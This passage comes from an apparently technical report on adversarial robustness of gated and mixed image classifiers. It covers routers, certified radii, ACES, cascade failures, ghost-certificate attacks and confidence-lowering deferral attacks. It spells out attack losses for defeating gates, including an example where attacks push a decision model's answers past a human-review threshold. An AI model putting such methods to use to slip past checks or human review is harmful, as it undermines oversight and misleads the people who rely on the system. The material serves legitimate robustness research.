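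He used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, though none of the papers claimed this. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely. For detectors with a mathematical proof of robustness, the best results were close to what the theorem predicts from the best provably robust classifiers.

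The theorem doesn't apply directly to a switching classifier, which never rejects an image. But an ideal gate would provide a detector that outputs g's label when α = 0 and rejects the image when α = 1. With the CIFAR-10 network from MixedNUTS as g, this detector would label 98.50% of clean images correctly and would never give an altered image a wrong label. By the theorem, such a detector at ε = 8/255 would imply a classifier with 98.50% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best figure Tramèr could cite in 2021 for networks trained without extra data was about 79%.

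The result is less discouraging for a system that only needs g's clean accuracy and h's robust accuracy. If h would misclassify an attacked input anyway, missing the attack doesn't push the system's robust accuracy below h's. A gate can therefore work well without being a good attack detector, and the class-gap rule isn't designed to detect attacks at all.

### Routers in mixtures of experts

Trained gates are also common outside this field, in a design called a mixture of experts. It has several networks, or experts, and a router that sets each one's weight for a given input. Some routers use every expert, while others use only the one or two with the highest weights. Adaptive smoothing is a mixture of two experts. Several papers since 2025 have tried to make larger mixtures robust, and they differ in whether they attack the router.

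Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, attacked the router and the experts separately. Their system for CIFAR-10 had four ResNet-18 experts and a router that picked one of them. To attack the router, they searched for a change to the image that altered the router's output weights, while the experts still received the original image. To attack the experts, they did the reverse. They then gave the altered image to the whole system. After standard training, the system had 92.14% accuracy on clean images. PGD reduced this to 54.67% when aimed at the router and to 3.11% when aimed at the experts, so they concluded that the experts are the weak part.

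But PGD on the whole system left accuracy at 52.54%. An attack on the whole system should do at least as much damage as an attack on the experts alone, so this one must have missed changes that would have worked. One likely reason is that picking a single expert is an abrupt choice with no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues also tried a smooth attack, which replaces that choice with a weighted average while searching for the change. It reduced accuracy to 46.02%, still far above 3.11%. They sensibly measure a system's robustness by the lowest of the three results.

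The router may also be weaker than it looked. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested an adversarially trained system for video. Accuracy stayed above 42% under ordinary PGD on the router, but an attack designed for the router lowered it by nearly 20 points more, and a version that steered each video towards the least confident expert lowered it by nearly 24 points more than PGD. If the same is true for images, the 54.67% is due as much to a weak attack as to a strong router.

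A router can also choose badly when an attack does not target it separately. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a ResNet with sets of experts, trained it adversarially on CIFAR-100 and attacked the whole network with PGD and AutoPGD. They then switched off the router and sent every image through one fixed expert. With one of their training methods, the router did better than a fixed expert on clean images, but in three of five versions some fixed experts did better under attack. The best fixed expert beat an ordinary ResNet by up to 7.5 points. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that a few experts became robust because the router had sent them most of the training images. The router still did not use these experts consistently under attack.

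Zhang and colleagues also built a dual model, which averages a standard mixture of experts and a robust one. Each half has its own trained router, but the weight between the halves is fixed, so this part of the system works like an ordinary mixed classifier. In these tests they attacked the whole system and each half, but not the routers separately. With α = 0.7 on CIFAR-10, the dual model had 89.81% clean accuracy and kept 67.81% under PGD. AutoAttack gave a very different result:

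| Training of the two halves | Clean | AutoAttack on the whole | AutoAttack on the robust half | AutoAttack on the standard half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 89.81% | 33.64% | 34.20% | 14.34% |
| Joint | 92.29% | 54.55% | 51.13% | 45.55% |

An attacker can choose to target only the standard half, so the robust accuracy of the separately trained system is at most 14.34%. This fits the margin lemma. At α = 0.7, the robust half needs a margin of 0.43 to guarantee that its prediction overrides the standard half's, and Zhang and colleagues observed that it was often not confident enough. Joint training increased its margins in all ten classes and raised the lowest result to 45.55%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset tested with a smaller attack limit of 2/255, the lowest result rose only from 26.88% to 28.82%.

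In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) used a soft gate, which gives some weight to each of nine ResNet-18 experts. They first trained one expert on clean images, four on fast gradient sign attacks and four on PGD attacks, and then trained all nine together with the gate. The gate is a small network that takes raw pixels as input. It averages the experts' logits instead of their probabilities, so nothing limits how far one badly fooled expert can move the result.

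Their attacks used gradients from the whole system, including the gate, but they did not attack the gate separately. On CIFAR-10, the system's accuracy was 91.19% on clean images and 64.20% under 100 steps of PGD with three restarts. A test that they call adaptive gave 64.32%, but it was essentially ordinary PGD, because the adaptation consists of averaging over random outputs and this system's outputs are not random.

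The 64% is probably much too high. Under the same 100-step attack, an undefended ResNet-18 kept 37.07% accuracy, and seven other undefended networks kept between 38% and 46%. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, 20 steps of PGD at the same limit reduced a standard ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.10%. Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that gradient masking cannot explain their results, because accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger. But the accuracy of their undefended ResNet-18 barely changed between 10 and 100 steps, which suggests that the attack had stalled. They did not run AutoAttack, which might have revealed the problem.

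## Gates that come with a proof

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracy figures for trained gates, but it cannot invalidate a certificate, which holds for every change to an image below a stated size, called the certified radius. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system labels correctly and can certify at a given radius. The system's true robust accuracy at that radius lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest attack so far.

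Many certificates measure the change as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a distance of 1.0 allows a change of about 0.66/255 to every value, or a change from 0 to full brightness in a single value. The usual attack limit for ImageNet, 4/255 on every value, allows a distance of up to 6.1. A certificate at radius 1.0 therefore covers much smaller changes than the usual tests allow.

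### Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of distance that its input moves. Suppose that each of the robust classifier h's probabilities has the constant L. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the probability of h's top class y falls by at most L · r, and that of any other class i rises by at most L · r. The lead of y over i shrinks by at most 2L · r, so the label cannot change within a radius of

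(h_y − h_i) / 2L,

where i is the runner-up. Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, give this as the standard Lipschitz certificate. If h's two highest probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05 and L is 1, the radius is 0.85/2 = 0.425.

The bound can be pessimistic, because it assumes that the top class's score falls as fast as possible while its rival's rises as fast as possible. In one of Petrov and colleagues' examples, the input is a single number and the scores of both classes rise together. Treating the two scores separately certifies that the input can increase by 0.17 without changing the label, while using the difference between them certifies an increase of 1.0. A bigger problem in practice is that ordinary deep networks have very large Lipschitz constants, so designers usually have to build or train h to keep its constant small.

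Randomized smoothing gets around this by taking a majority vote of the network's labels for many noisy copies of the image. When an attacker moves the image slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The vote therefore changes gradually, even if the network underneath is very jagged. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class gets a share p of the vote, where p is above one half, the certified radius is

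σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, giving 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.90 and 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.5, a 90% vote gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99% vote gives 1.16. More noise allows larger radii but makes the copies harder to classify.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates a cautious lower bound from a sample of noisy copies. The certificate then has a chance of being wrong, typically 1 in 1,000. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the lower bound on p is about 0.99992, and the radius is at most about 3.8σ.

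### The certified radius of a mixture

By the margin lemma, a mixture keeps h's answer wherever h leads every other class by at least t = (1 − α)/α. To certify the mixture, one therefore has to find how far an attacker must move the image before h's lead could fall to t instead of to zero. Bai and colleagues proved in their paper on adaptive smoothing that, for α of at least 1/2, the radius is the smallest value, over all classes i other than y, of

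[α · (h_y − h_i) − (1 − α)] / [α · (L_y + L_i)],

where L_y and L_i are the Lipschitz constants of the two classes' probabilities.

For the example above with α = 0.8, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.48 and the denominator is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the radius is 0.30. The lead starts at 0.85 and shrinks by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it cannot fall to the threshold of 0.25 before a distance of 0.30. The robust model alone has a radius of 0.425.

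With these constants, giving g a fifth of the weight reduces the certified radius of every image by 0.125, and images whose radius was smaller than that lose their certificate. Raising α to 0.9 would increase the radius in the example to 0.37, and lowering it to 0.6 would reduce it to 0.09. If α is below about 0.54, there is no certificate, because the threshold is higher than h's lead on the unaltered image.

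The formula does not depend on the standard classifier g, so a designer can use the most accurate one available and make its output one-hot without affecting any certificate. The formula also works for a trained gate with a minimum α, since the designer can plug that minimum into the formula.

A smoothed classifier can also serve as h. Its probabilities have a Lipschitz constant of about 0.8/σ, so σ = 0.8 gives a constant of 1 and the same radii as before. But a smoothed classifier's probabilities change more slowly when they are close to 0 or 1, and a bound that uses this fact gives the example a radius of 1.17 without mixing. Bai and colleagues proved a similar bound for mixtures,

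(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(α · h_y) − Φ⁻¹(α · h_i + 1 − α)],

which gives 0.52 for α = 0.8. By this calculation, mixing costs more than half of the radius.

Much of that loss comes from the proof rather than the mixture. Bai and colleagues scale h's probabilities by α before applying the smoothing bound. One can instead apply the bound to h's own probabilities and then use the margin lemma. At a distance of 0.91, the top class's probability is at least 0.56 and the runner-up's is at most 0.31, so the lead is still at least 0.25. The same mixture therefore has a certified radius of 0.91.

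Bai and colleagues compared certified mixtures with ordinary smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10. They gave the mixture's h more noise, which increases the radii but lowers clean accuracy, and then chose α so that g restored the clean accuracy to that of a smoothed classifier with less noise. With the simple Lipschitz bound for both, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. With the tighter bounds, the ordinary smoothed classifier could certify more images. Bai and colleagues attribute this to smoothed classifiers often giving right answers with little confidence far from the original image. The mixture can't use these answers because it needs a lead of at least t. The mixture's loose bound is probably another reason.

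They also argue that the Lipschitz formula helps explain why mixtures with adversarially trained networks are robust. For one such network, they used PGD to estimate how much its probabilities can change under perturbations of up to 8/255, and got an average of 0.125 per class. However, this average includes all ten classes, most of which probably change very little, so the two that matter for the certificate, the top class and its main rival, could each change by much more. PGD might also miss the largest change, so even for those two classes it would give an estimate and not a proof.

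### Choosing one network and certifying the choice

A mixture can certify only h's answers, and it needs h to be confident throughout the certified region. Selection architectures use an explicit gate instead. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, introduced ACE, which combines a small certified network with any accurate one. In this report's notation, the system outputs

s(x) · h(x) + (1 − s(x)) · g(x),

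where h(x) and g(x) are the networks' answers and the selector s(x) is either 1 or 0. Each image therefore goes entirely to one network.

ACE has two kinds of selector. One is a separate network that learns which images h is likely to certify. The other uses the entropy of h's output, which is low when h puts most of its probability on a few classes. ACE uses h's prediction if the entropy is below a threshold and g's otherwise. The project's code, eth-sri's *ACE*, includes both selectors. Its instructions suggest starting the separate network from a copy of the certified network. For the entropy selector, they suggest retraining the certified network with an extra entropy term. They also advise against trying to certify g, because it is usually too large and has not been trained for certification.

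The selector needs its own certificate because h's certificate doesn't cover a switch to g. Suppose h is guaranteed to label a photograph "fox" within a radius of 1.0, and the selector chooses h. If a change of length 0.3 can flip the selector, an attacker can make the system output g's label instead, and the same change can probably make g wrong. The system's certified radius is therefore the smaller of the selector's radius and h's radius. When the selector chooses g, the certified radius is zero because g has no certificate.

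On CIFAR-10, ACE had a clean accuracy of 90.1% and a certified accuracy of 27.5% for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. Müller and colleagues describe ACE as the first system to combine such high clean accuracy with meaningful certified robustness. However, the 2/255 limit is a quarter of the usual 8/255, and ACE's certification methods are too slow for large networks.

### How ACES works

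Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extended ACE to ImageNet by smoothing both the certified network and the selector. Their system, ACES, labels and certifies an image as follows:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image. Record the majority label from h and the majority choice from the selector.
2. Make 100,000 more noisy copies and count how often h and the selector repeat those choices. Calculate a cautious lower bound on the true share for each. Each bound has a 0.05% chance of being wrong, so the total for the two is at most 0.1%.
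3. If the selector's choice is h and both bounds are above one half, output h's majority label. The certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹ of the lower of the two bounds.
4. If the selector's choice is g and its bound is at least one half, run g once on the original image and output its label with a radius of zero.
5. If the selector's vote is too close to call but g agrees with h's majority label, and h's bound is at least one half, output that label with a radius of zero.
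6. Otherwise, abstain.

For example, suppose σ = 0.5, h's bound is 0.99 and the selector's is 0.90. On its own, h would have a radius of 1.16, but the selector's radius is 0.64, so the system's radius is also 0.64.

Horváth and colleagues tested ACES on 500 ImageNet images. For g, they used an EfficientNet-B7, and for h a ResNet-50 that they had trained to give consistent answers under noise. The selector used h's entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, the results were:

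| Entropy threshold | Images sent to h | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.25 | Certified accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0% | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 33.6% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 43.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 48.4% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 57.2% | 51.6% | 42.2% |

At a threshold of 0.1, ACES has 80.0% clean accuracy, 3.4 points below g alone, and 28.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. This recovers 87% of the gap in clean accuracy between h and g and keeps 67% of h's certified accuracy. At a threshold of 0.3, it recovers 44% of the gap and keeps 93% of h's certified accuracy. These results are good for a certified system, because smoothing greatly lowers clean accuracy. With a noisier h, ACES had 15.8 points more clean accuracy than an ordinary smoothed ResNet-50 with the same average certified radius.

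But most of the correct answers at the 0.1 threshold have no protection. The selector sends 55% of the images to g, and an attacker who doesn't change the selector's choice only has to fool a standard network. Accuracy under a strong attack would therefore probably be below 45%, even though clean accuracy is 80%.

The noise level σ has to suit the size of the changes the designer expects. With σ = 0.25 and a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, ACES had 80.0% clean accuracy and 47.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, well above the 33.6% in the table. It certified nothing at radius 1.0, because the largest radius it can certify is 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at this noise level. With σ = 1.0, it had 66.8% clean accuracy and still certified 22.6% of images at radius 2.0.

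A separately trained selector worked much better than entropy in ACE, but entropy worked better in ACES. Entropy also makes tuning easy, because the designer can save the networks' outputs once and try any threshold without running the networks again. Choosing a threshold for MixedNUTS is quick for the same reason.

Abstaining has a small effect on accuracy. When every image goes to h, clean accuracy is 57.2% with a quicker procedure that only identifies the most common label, and 55.4% with the full procedure, which abstains if it cannot show that the top label has more than half the vote.

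The main drawback of ACES is that it needs a lot of computation. Labelling and certifying the 500 images took 23.8 hours on one graphics card, or almost three minutes per image. Using a larger g adds almost nothing to this total, because g processes only the original image while h processes many noisy copies.

### Why cascades fail

A cascade is a simpler way to combine certified networks. It tries them in a fixed order and outputs the label of the first one that can certify its answer at the required radius ε. If none can, it outputs the last network's label without a certificate. Every certificate the cascade passes on is true of the network that issued it, so the cascade seems safe.

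Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that it is not safe. Their counterexample is easiest to follow when the input is a single number. Let ε be 1, and suppose there are two networks:

- Network A outputs "cat" above 0 and "dog" below it.
- Network B outputs "cat" above 3 and "dog" below it.

Each network can certify its label wherever its boundary is more than 1 away. The cascade tries A before B.

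At an input of 0.5, A outputs "cat" but cannot certify it at radius 1, because its boundary is only 0.5 away. B outputs "dog" and can certify it, because its boundary is 2.5 away, so the cascade outputs "dog" with a certificate of radius 1. At 1.2, A can certify "cat", so the cascade outputs "cat". The two inputs are 0.7 apart, so the cascade's certificate at 0.5 is false.

Each network's own certificate is correct. A outputs "cat" everywhere from 0.2 to 2.2, and B outputs "dog" everywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. The mistake is the same as leaving the selector in ACE uncertified, because the cascade's gate checks whether A has a certificate, and the result can change within the radius.

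Mangal and colleagues turned the counterexample into an attack. It starts with the cascade's label y for an image and lists the networks that label the image differently. A network that outputs y for the image is not worth attacking, because a certificate for another label at any point within ε would also have to cover the original image. The last network is an exception, because the cascade can use its label without a certificate.

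For each network on the list, the attack uses 100 steps of PGD to look for a nearby image where that network certifies a different label and every earlier network certifies nothing. The last network only has to predict a different label, not certify it. Running the certifiers at every step would be slow, so the attack uses confidence instead. It raises the target network's score for the different label and pushes the earlier networks towards giving all classes equal probability.

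Mangal and colleagues tested the attack on cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues had published in 2018. These are some of the results for limits on the change to each pixel value, including two for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

| Cascade | Certified accuracy of best single network | Certified accuracy claimed for cascade | Share of those certificates broken | Cascade's accuracy under attack |
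|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 16.00% | 23.79% |

In the worst case, the attack broke 88.87% of the certificates on images that the cascade had labelled correctly. Another cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.33%, but its accuracy under attack was 11.17%, far below the certified accuracy of its best single network.

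The damage was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best member, but in their main results this is true in only 7 of 15 settings, all on MNIST, where the cascades contain more networks. A stronger attack might still lower the CIFAR-10 figures. When Mangal and colleagues used the real certifier instead of confidence on one MNIST cascade, accuracy fell from 7.67% to 4.93%. Even one broken certificate is a serious problem, because a certificate is supposed to make testing with further attacks unnecessary.

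When a switching classifier uses h's label if h has a certificate and g's label otherwise, a certificate for h at an image does not guarantee that the system's label stays the same within the certified radius. Every image within the radius gets the same label from h, but h may fail to certify that label at some of them. The system then outputs g's label, which may be different.

Lipschitz certificates allow a simple correction, because moving an image by a distance d reduces its certified radius by at most d. If the gate accepts h's answer only when the radius is at least ρ, and h has a larger radius R at some image, then every image within R − ρ of it also passes the gate. R − ρ is therefore a valid certificate for the whole system. The mixture's certificate has this form. Requiring a lead of 0.25 when L is 1 is the same as requiring a radius of 0.125, so the mixture's radius is 0.425 −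 0.125 = 0.30.

### Weighted voting

Mangal and colleagues proposed voting as a sound alternative to cascades. Every network gets a fixed weight, the weights add up to 1, and the system outputs the label with the most weight behind it. The system can certify that label if the weight of the networks that certify it is greater than

(the weight of all networks without a certificate) + (the weight of the networks that certify any one other label).

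No attack within ε can change the label given by a network that has a certificate. The rule treats all the other networks as if they would switch to the same rival label. If the winning label would still win, no attack within ε can change the outcome.

With three networks of equal weight, two that certify "fox" are enough to certify the vote, because their combined weight of 2/3 is greater than the remaining 1/3. Voting this way can improve certified accuracy. Mangal and colleagues imagine three networks that can each certify correct answers on 50 of 100 images. If exactly two networks certify the correct answer on each of 75 images, the vote has a certified accuracy of 75%. They found it difficult to get an improvement on realistic datasets. The networks have to be good on different images, but also overlap enough for two of them to agree.

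Voting also requires running every network and its certifier on every image, whereas a cascade can stop at the first certificate. Nor is voting useful for combining one robust network with one standard network. Since g never has a certificate, the system could certify an image only if h had more weight than g. But then h would outvote g whenever they disagreed, and g could never correct h's mistakes. A mixture avoids this because it uses h's probabilities as well as its label, so g can override h when h's confidence is low.

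Petrov and colleagues proved that averaging the outputs of several robust classifiers can also lose certificates, even for input changes that every one of the classifiers certifies. In the worst case, the average can certify nothing. The averaged system therefore needs its own proof, like the one the mixture has.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues exploited this in 2026 with GhostCert, an attack on smoothed classifiers. It searches for an altered image that the classifier mislabels and certifies with a large radius.

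The attacker knows the network and the noise level. GhostCert adds the same change to a batch of noisy copies of an image and uses PGD to adjust that change so that the network mislabels as many copies as possible. A larger majority for the wrong label produces a larger certified radius. To make the change less noticeable, GhostCert alters only the parts of the image that most affect the network's output, and uses an image segmentation model to follow the outlines of objects.

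Vo and colleagues used GhostCert to attack a single smoothed ResNet-50, an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks, and DensePure, which removes noise from the copies before classifying them. For each defence and noise level, they used 100 ImageNet images that the system had labelled and certified correctly. They allowed changes with a Euclidean length of 2 to 10. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert made the ensemble mislabel almost all the images, compared with about 40% for the earlier Shadow Attack. When the attacker chose which wrong label to produce, GhostCert succeeded more than 80% of the time and Shadow Attack just over 20%. DensePure was the most resistant, but GhostCert's success rate against it ranged from 30% to 100% at σ = 0.25, depending on the size of the change.

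The false labels often came with large certified radii. One original image had a certified radius of 0.40, and a change of length 4 produced a mislabelled version with a radius of 1.23. In attacks on the single network, mislabelled images usually had radii close to or larger than those of the originals.

None of this contradicts a certificate, as Vo and colleagues acknowledge. The original image's certificate covered only changes shorter than 0.40, and the attack's change was ten times as long. The altered image's certificate is also true, because the classifier gives the same wrong label to everything within 1.23 of it. Two certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, so the attacker had to move the image by at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63.

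People might not notice changes well beyond that distance. A change of length 4, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, would alter each value by less than 3/255. In a small user study, participants judged GhostCert's images more natural than those from Shadow Attack between 58% and 74% of the time. The study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the changes without being asked to compare two images.

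For a gate that trusts h whenever h has a certificate, GhostCert means that a large radius is not evidence that an image is clean or that its label is right. Requiring a larger radius makes the attack harder only because the attacker has to move the image farther. The system's own certificates remain valid if they cover the gate as well as h. The gate does no worse than h alone on the attacked images, since h gets them wrong. It may miss a chance to do better, because g often labels an image correctly when the attack targets only h.

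Preventing a certificate may be more useful to the attacker than faking one. When Vo and colleagues aimed for a chosen label with changes of length 2, the single network with σ = 0.5 abstained on 84% of the images. An ordinary smoothed classifier gives no answer when it abstains, but a gate that sends uncertified images to g would answer with g's label. The attacker would then only have to fool g with the same small change.

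## What an attacker must do to defeat the gate

An attacker can defeat a switching classifier by making the robust network h confident enough in a wrong label that the gate outputs it. Alternatively, the attacker can fool the standard network g while making h unsure enough that the gate outputs g's label. In either case, both networks receive the same altered image, so a single alteration must produce every effect the attack needs.

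Under the class-gap rule, the exact conditions depend on what g predicts. Suppose the correct class is y and the threshold is t.

- If g still predicts y, the attacker needs h to put some wrong class ahead of y by more than t.
- If g predicts a wrong class k, the attacker needs h's probability for y to be less than t above its probability for k. If h predicts a wrong class too, the system is wrong whatever the class gap.

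For example, suppose α = 0.8, so that t = 0.25, and the input is a photograph of a cat. Before the attack, h gives cat 0.70 and dog 0.20, and g predicts cat. The attacker finds a change to the photograph that makes h give cat 0.55 and dog 0.35 and makes g predict dog. The table also shows what would happen if the change affected only one of the networks.

| Networks affected | h, cat | h, dog | g's label | Mixture, cat | Mixture, dog | Output |
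|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.20 | cat | 0.76 | 0.16 | cat |
| Only g | 0.70 | 0.20 | dog | 0.56 | 0.36 | cat |
| Only h | 0.55 | 0.35 | cat | 0.64 | 0.28 | cat |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.35 | dog | 0.44 | 0.48 | dog |

In the last row the system outputs dog, although h still predicts cat with a lead of 0.20. An attacker facing h alone would have to remove its whole lead of 0.50. Because g predicts dog, the attacker here only had to remove slightly more than half of it. If g still predicted cat, the attacker would have to put dog ahead by more than 0.25 in h, which is harder than fooling h alone.

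The output also depends on which wrong label g predicts. If the attacker had made g predict truck, to which h gives at most 0.10, truck would have scored at most 0.28 and the output would still have been cat.

### A loss that targets both networks

The attacker can pursue both aims at once by attacking the mixture's own scores. For each wrong class i, the attacker looks for a change δ within the limit ε that maximises

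J_i(δ) = (1 − α) · [g_i(x + δ) − g_y(x + δ)] + α · [h_i(x + δ) − h_y(x + δ)].

This is the score of class i minus the score of the correct class, so the system is wrong whenever J_i is positive for any i. The first bracket grows as g's output shifts towards i, and the second grows as h's margin for y shrinks. In the example, J for dog is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.20) = 0.04. A one-hot g has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to use g's ordinary probabilities during the search.

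The first bracket cannot exceed 1, so it stops growing once g assigns nearly all its probability to dog. The remaining steps of the attack then act almost entirely on h, whose output is harder to change.

However, a high α can make the search miss attacks that would work. At α = 0.99, g accounts for only 1% of the loss, so the search may leave g's label unchanged even on images where fooling g would have been enough. The attacker can avoid this by searching with a different α from the system's, as Bai and colleagues did when they attacked MixedNUTS.

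Another option is to give each aim its own term, which drops to zero once the attacker has achieved that aim. For a chosen wrong class k, the attacker minimises

max(0, z_other − z_k + κ) + λ · max(0, h_y − h_k − t + κ).

Here z_k is g's raw score for k, z_other is its highest raw score for any other class, κ is a small safety margin, and λ balances the two terms. When both terms are zero, g predicts k and h's lead over k is below t, so the system is wrong. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a term like the second one, with κ = 0.02, against a gate that depends on a single network's margin.

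### Why one change may not fool both networks

Raising a pixel value may damage g but help h. Suppose, for simplicity, that both networks are linear, that every pixel value matters equally, and that the same direction of change damages both networks on only half of the values. On the other half, the attacker has to choose which network to damage. If the attacker chooses h on 90% of those values, the attack has 90% of its maximum effect on h and 10% of its maximum effect on g. If changing g's label took 40% of the maximum effect, only 60% would be left for h, and many of h's answers would probably stay the same.

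In practice, a small perturbation seems to be enough to change g's prediction. In Kalita and Singh's tests, attacks at 4/255, half the usual limit, changed at least 98% of the predictions of four standard networks. The protection is therefore likely to matter mainly on images where h's class gap is so close to the threshold t that even a slightly weaker attack on h would leave the gap above t.

The attacker also has to make g predict a class to which h assigns a fairly high probability, which is harder than making it predict any wrong class at all. But the class h ranks second often resembles the correct one, as dog resembles cat, and g is probably easiest to push towards similar classes.

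### Attacks on g, on h and on the mixture

In the adaptive smoothing paper, Bai and colleagues attacked fixed-α mixtures of the two ResNet-18 networks with PGD, using the gradient of g alone, of h alone, or of the whole mixture. They then measured the mixture's accuracy on the altered images.

A higher α raised accuracy when the attack targeted g alone or the whole mixture. It lowered accuracy when the attack targeted h alone, because changes that fool h mostly don't fool g.

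An attack on h alone therefore overstates the mixture's robustness. Under this attack, the mixture's accuracy is 44.17% at α = 1, the same as h's own, and higher at lower values of α, so the mixture seems more robust than the robust network inside it. Someone who attacked a mixture with images built against a public robust model could easily make this mistake.

For α above 0.55, neither attack on a single network lowered the mixture's accuracy more than the attack on the mixture itself. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that the mixture's robustness does not come from misleading gradients. The two networks are probably the best substitutes for the mixture in a transfer attack, so if the mixture's gradient were misleading, attacking one of them should have worked better. This is a useful check, but all three attacks were versions of PGD, and a stronger attack on the mixture could still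 lower its accuracy further.

Below 0.55, by implication, an attack on a single network sometimes did better than the attack on the mixture. That should not happen if the attack on the mixture searches well, because any change that fools the mixture is available to it. A careful tester would therefore run all three attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them failed.

### Rules that depend on g's confidence

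The class-gap rule uses only g's label. Rules that also use g's confidence are easier to defeat, because an attacker can raise that confidence at will.

If a gate outputs the label of the more confident network, an attacker can defeat it by making g confidently wrong, without changing h's output. For example, if h correctly predicts cat with a confidence of 0.90, the attacker can make g predict dog with a confidence of 0.99, and the system outputs dog. With the ResNet-18 pair, g's margin averaged 0.998 when PGD had fooled it, while h's median margin was 0.933 when it was right under attack. The gate would therefore choose g's wrong answers over most of h's right ones.

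Rescaling g's confidence, the usual remedy for an overconfident network, does not solve this problem. A fixed rescaling can lower all of g's margins without changing their order, and g's average margin is higher when it is wrong under attack than when it is right on clean images. If g's typical margin on a clean image is high enough to override h, its margin under attack will be too. Only h's confidence can then distinguish the two cases, and the class-gap rule already uses it without giving the attacker a second number to manipulate.

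A gate that outputs g's label whenever g is confident, and h's label otherwise, is weaker still. On clean images g is usually both confident and right, but an attacker only has to make it confidently wrong, and then h's answer has no effect. Even if h were perfect, the system would be about as robust as g, which keeps almost no accuracy under attack. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would not help much, since the confidence of standard networks under attack often exceeds it.

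### Gates that an attacker can open by lowering confidence

The simplest gate outputs h's label when h is confident and g's label otherwise. To defeat it, the attacker has to lower h's confidence below the threshold and fool g. Lowering h's confidence is harder than raising g's, because h's training makes its output difficult to change. But this gate is easier to defeat than the class-gap rule, because any wrong label from g is enough. In the example, the attacked h gives cat 0.55 and dog 0.35, a margin of 0.20. If the gate required a margin of 0.25, the system would use g's label and output truck if g predicted truck, whereas the class-gap rule would still output cat.

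Without robust training, a network's margin offers almost no protection. Gu and colleagues attacked a system in which a small network on a device answers when its margin is above a threshold and otherwise sends the image to a larger network in the cloud. Their attack used 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 to push the margin below the threshold, which raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

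The attack was meant to overload the cloud service, not to cause wrong answers. This kind of attack is also possible on a switching classifier that saves computation by running its second network only when the first is unsure. In a separate test, the accuracy of the larger network in the cloud fell from 90.6% to 82.4% on the 999 images that reached it, although the attack had not targeted that network. If the cloud network were used as g, this side effect alone would cause some wrong answers, and an attacker who targeted both networks would presumably cause many more.

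The same attack works on systems that process text and images together. *Forced Deferral* (2026) tested a trigger that lowers the confidence of a weaker multimodal model so that the system sends more inputs to a stronger one. The trigger lowered all three confidence measures tested, on both weak models and every dataset. Changing the confidence measure is therefore a weak defence by itself.

An attack can also make a gate reject good answers and accept bad ones at the same time. *JevAdvBench* (2026) describes a service that acts on answers from a decision model, Jev, when their confidence is at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. The test used requests that Jev had initially answered correctly and confidently. Without an attack, 99.4% of the answers stayed above the threshold, and none of those were wrong. Under attack, only 58.7% stayed above it, and 23.5% of those were wrong. The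 service therefore took a wrong action on 13.8% of the attacked requests, and a person had to handle another 41.3%.

### A case where gating by confidence helps

Trusting the standard network when it is confident can still be useful if the attacker has no access to gradients or confidences. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who can only submit images and see the labels. Its system has one standard network and applies a defence only when the network's confidence is below a threshold τ. The defence is either random noise, random cropping and resizing, or JPEG compression.

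An attacker who sees only labels has to search for the boundary between two classes. Suppose the original photograph shows a cat. The attacker starts from a very different image that the network labels as a bird, and blends the two images in varying proportions to find where the label changes. The attacker then searches the boundary near that point for a bird-labelled image closer to the original, and repeats the process.

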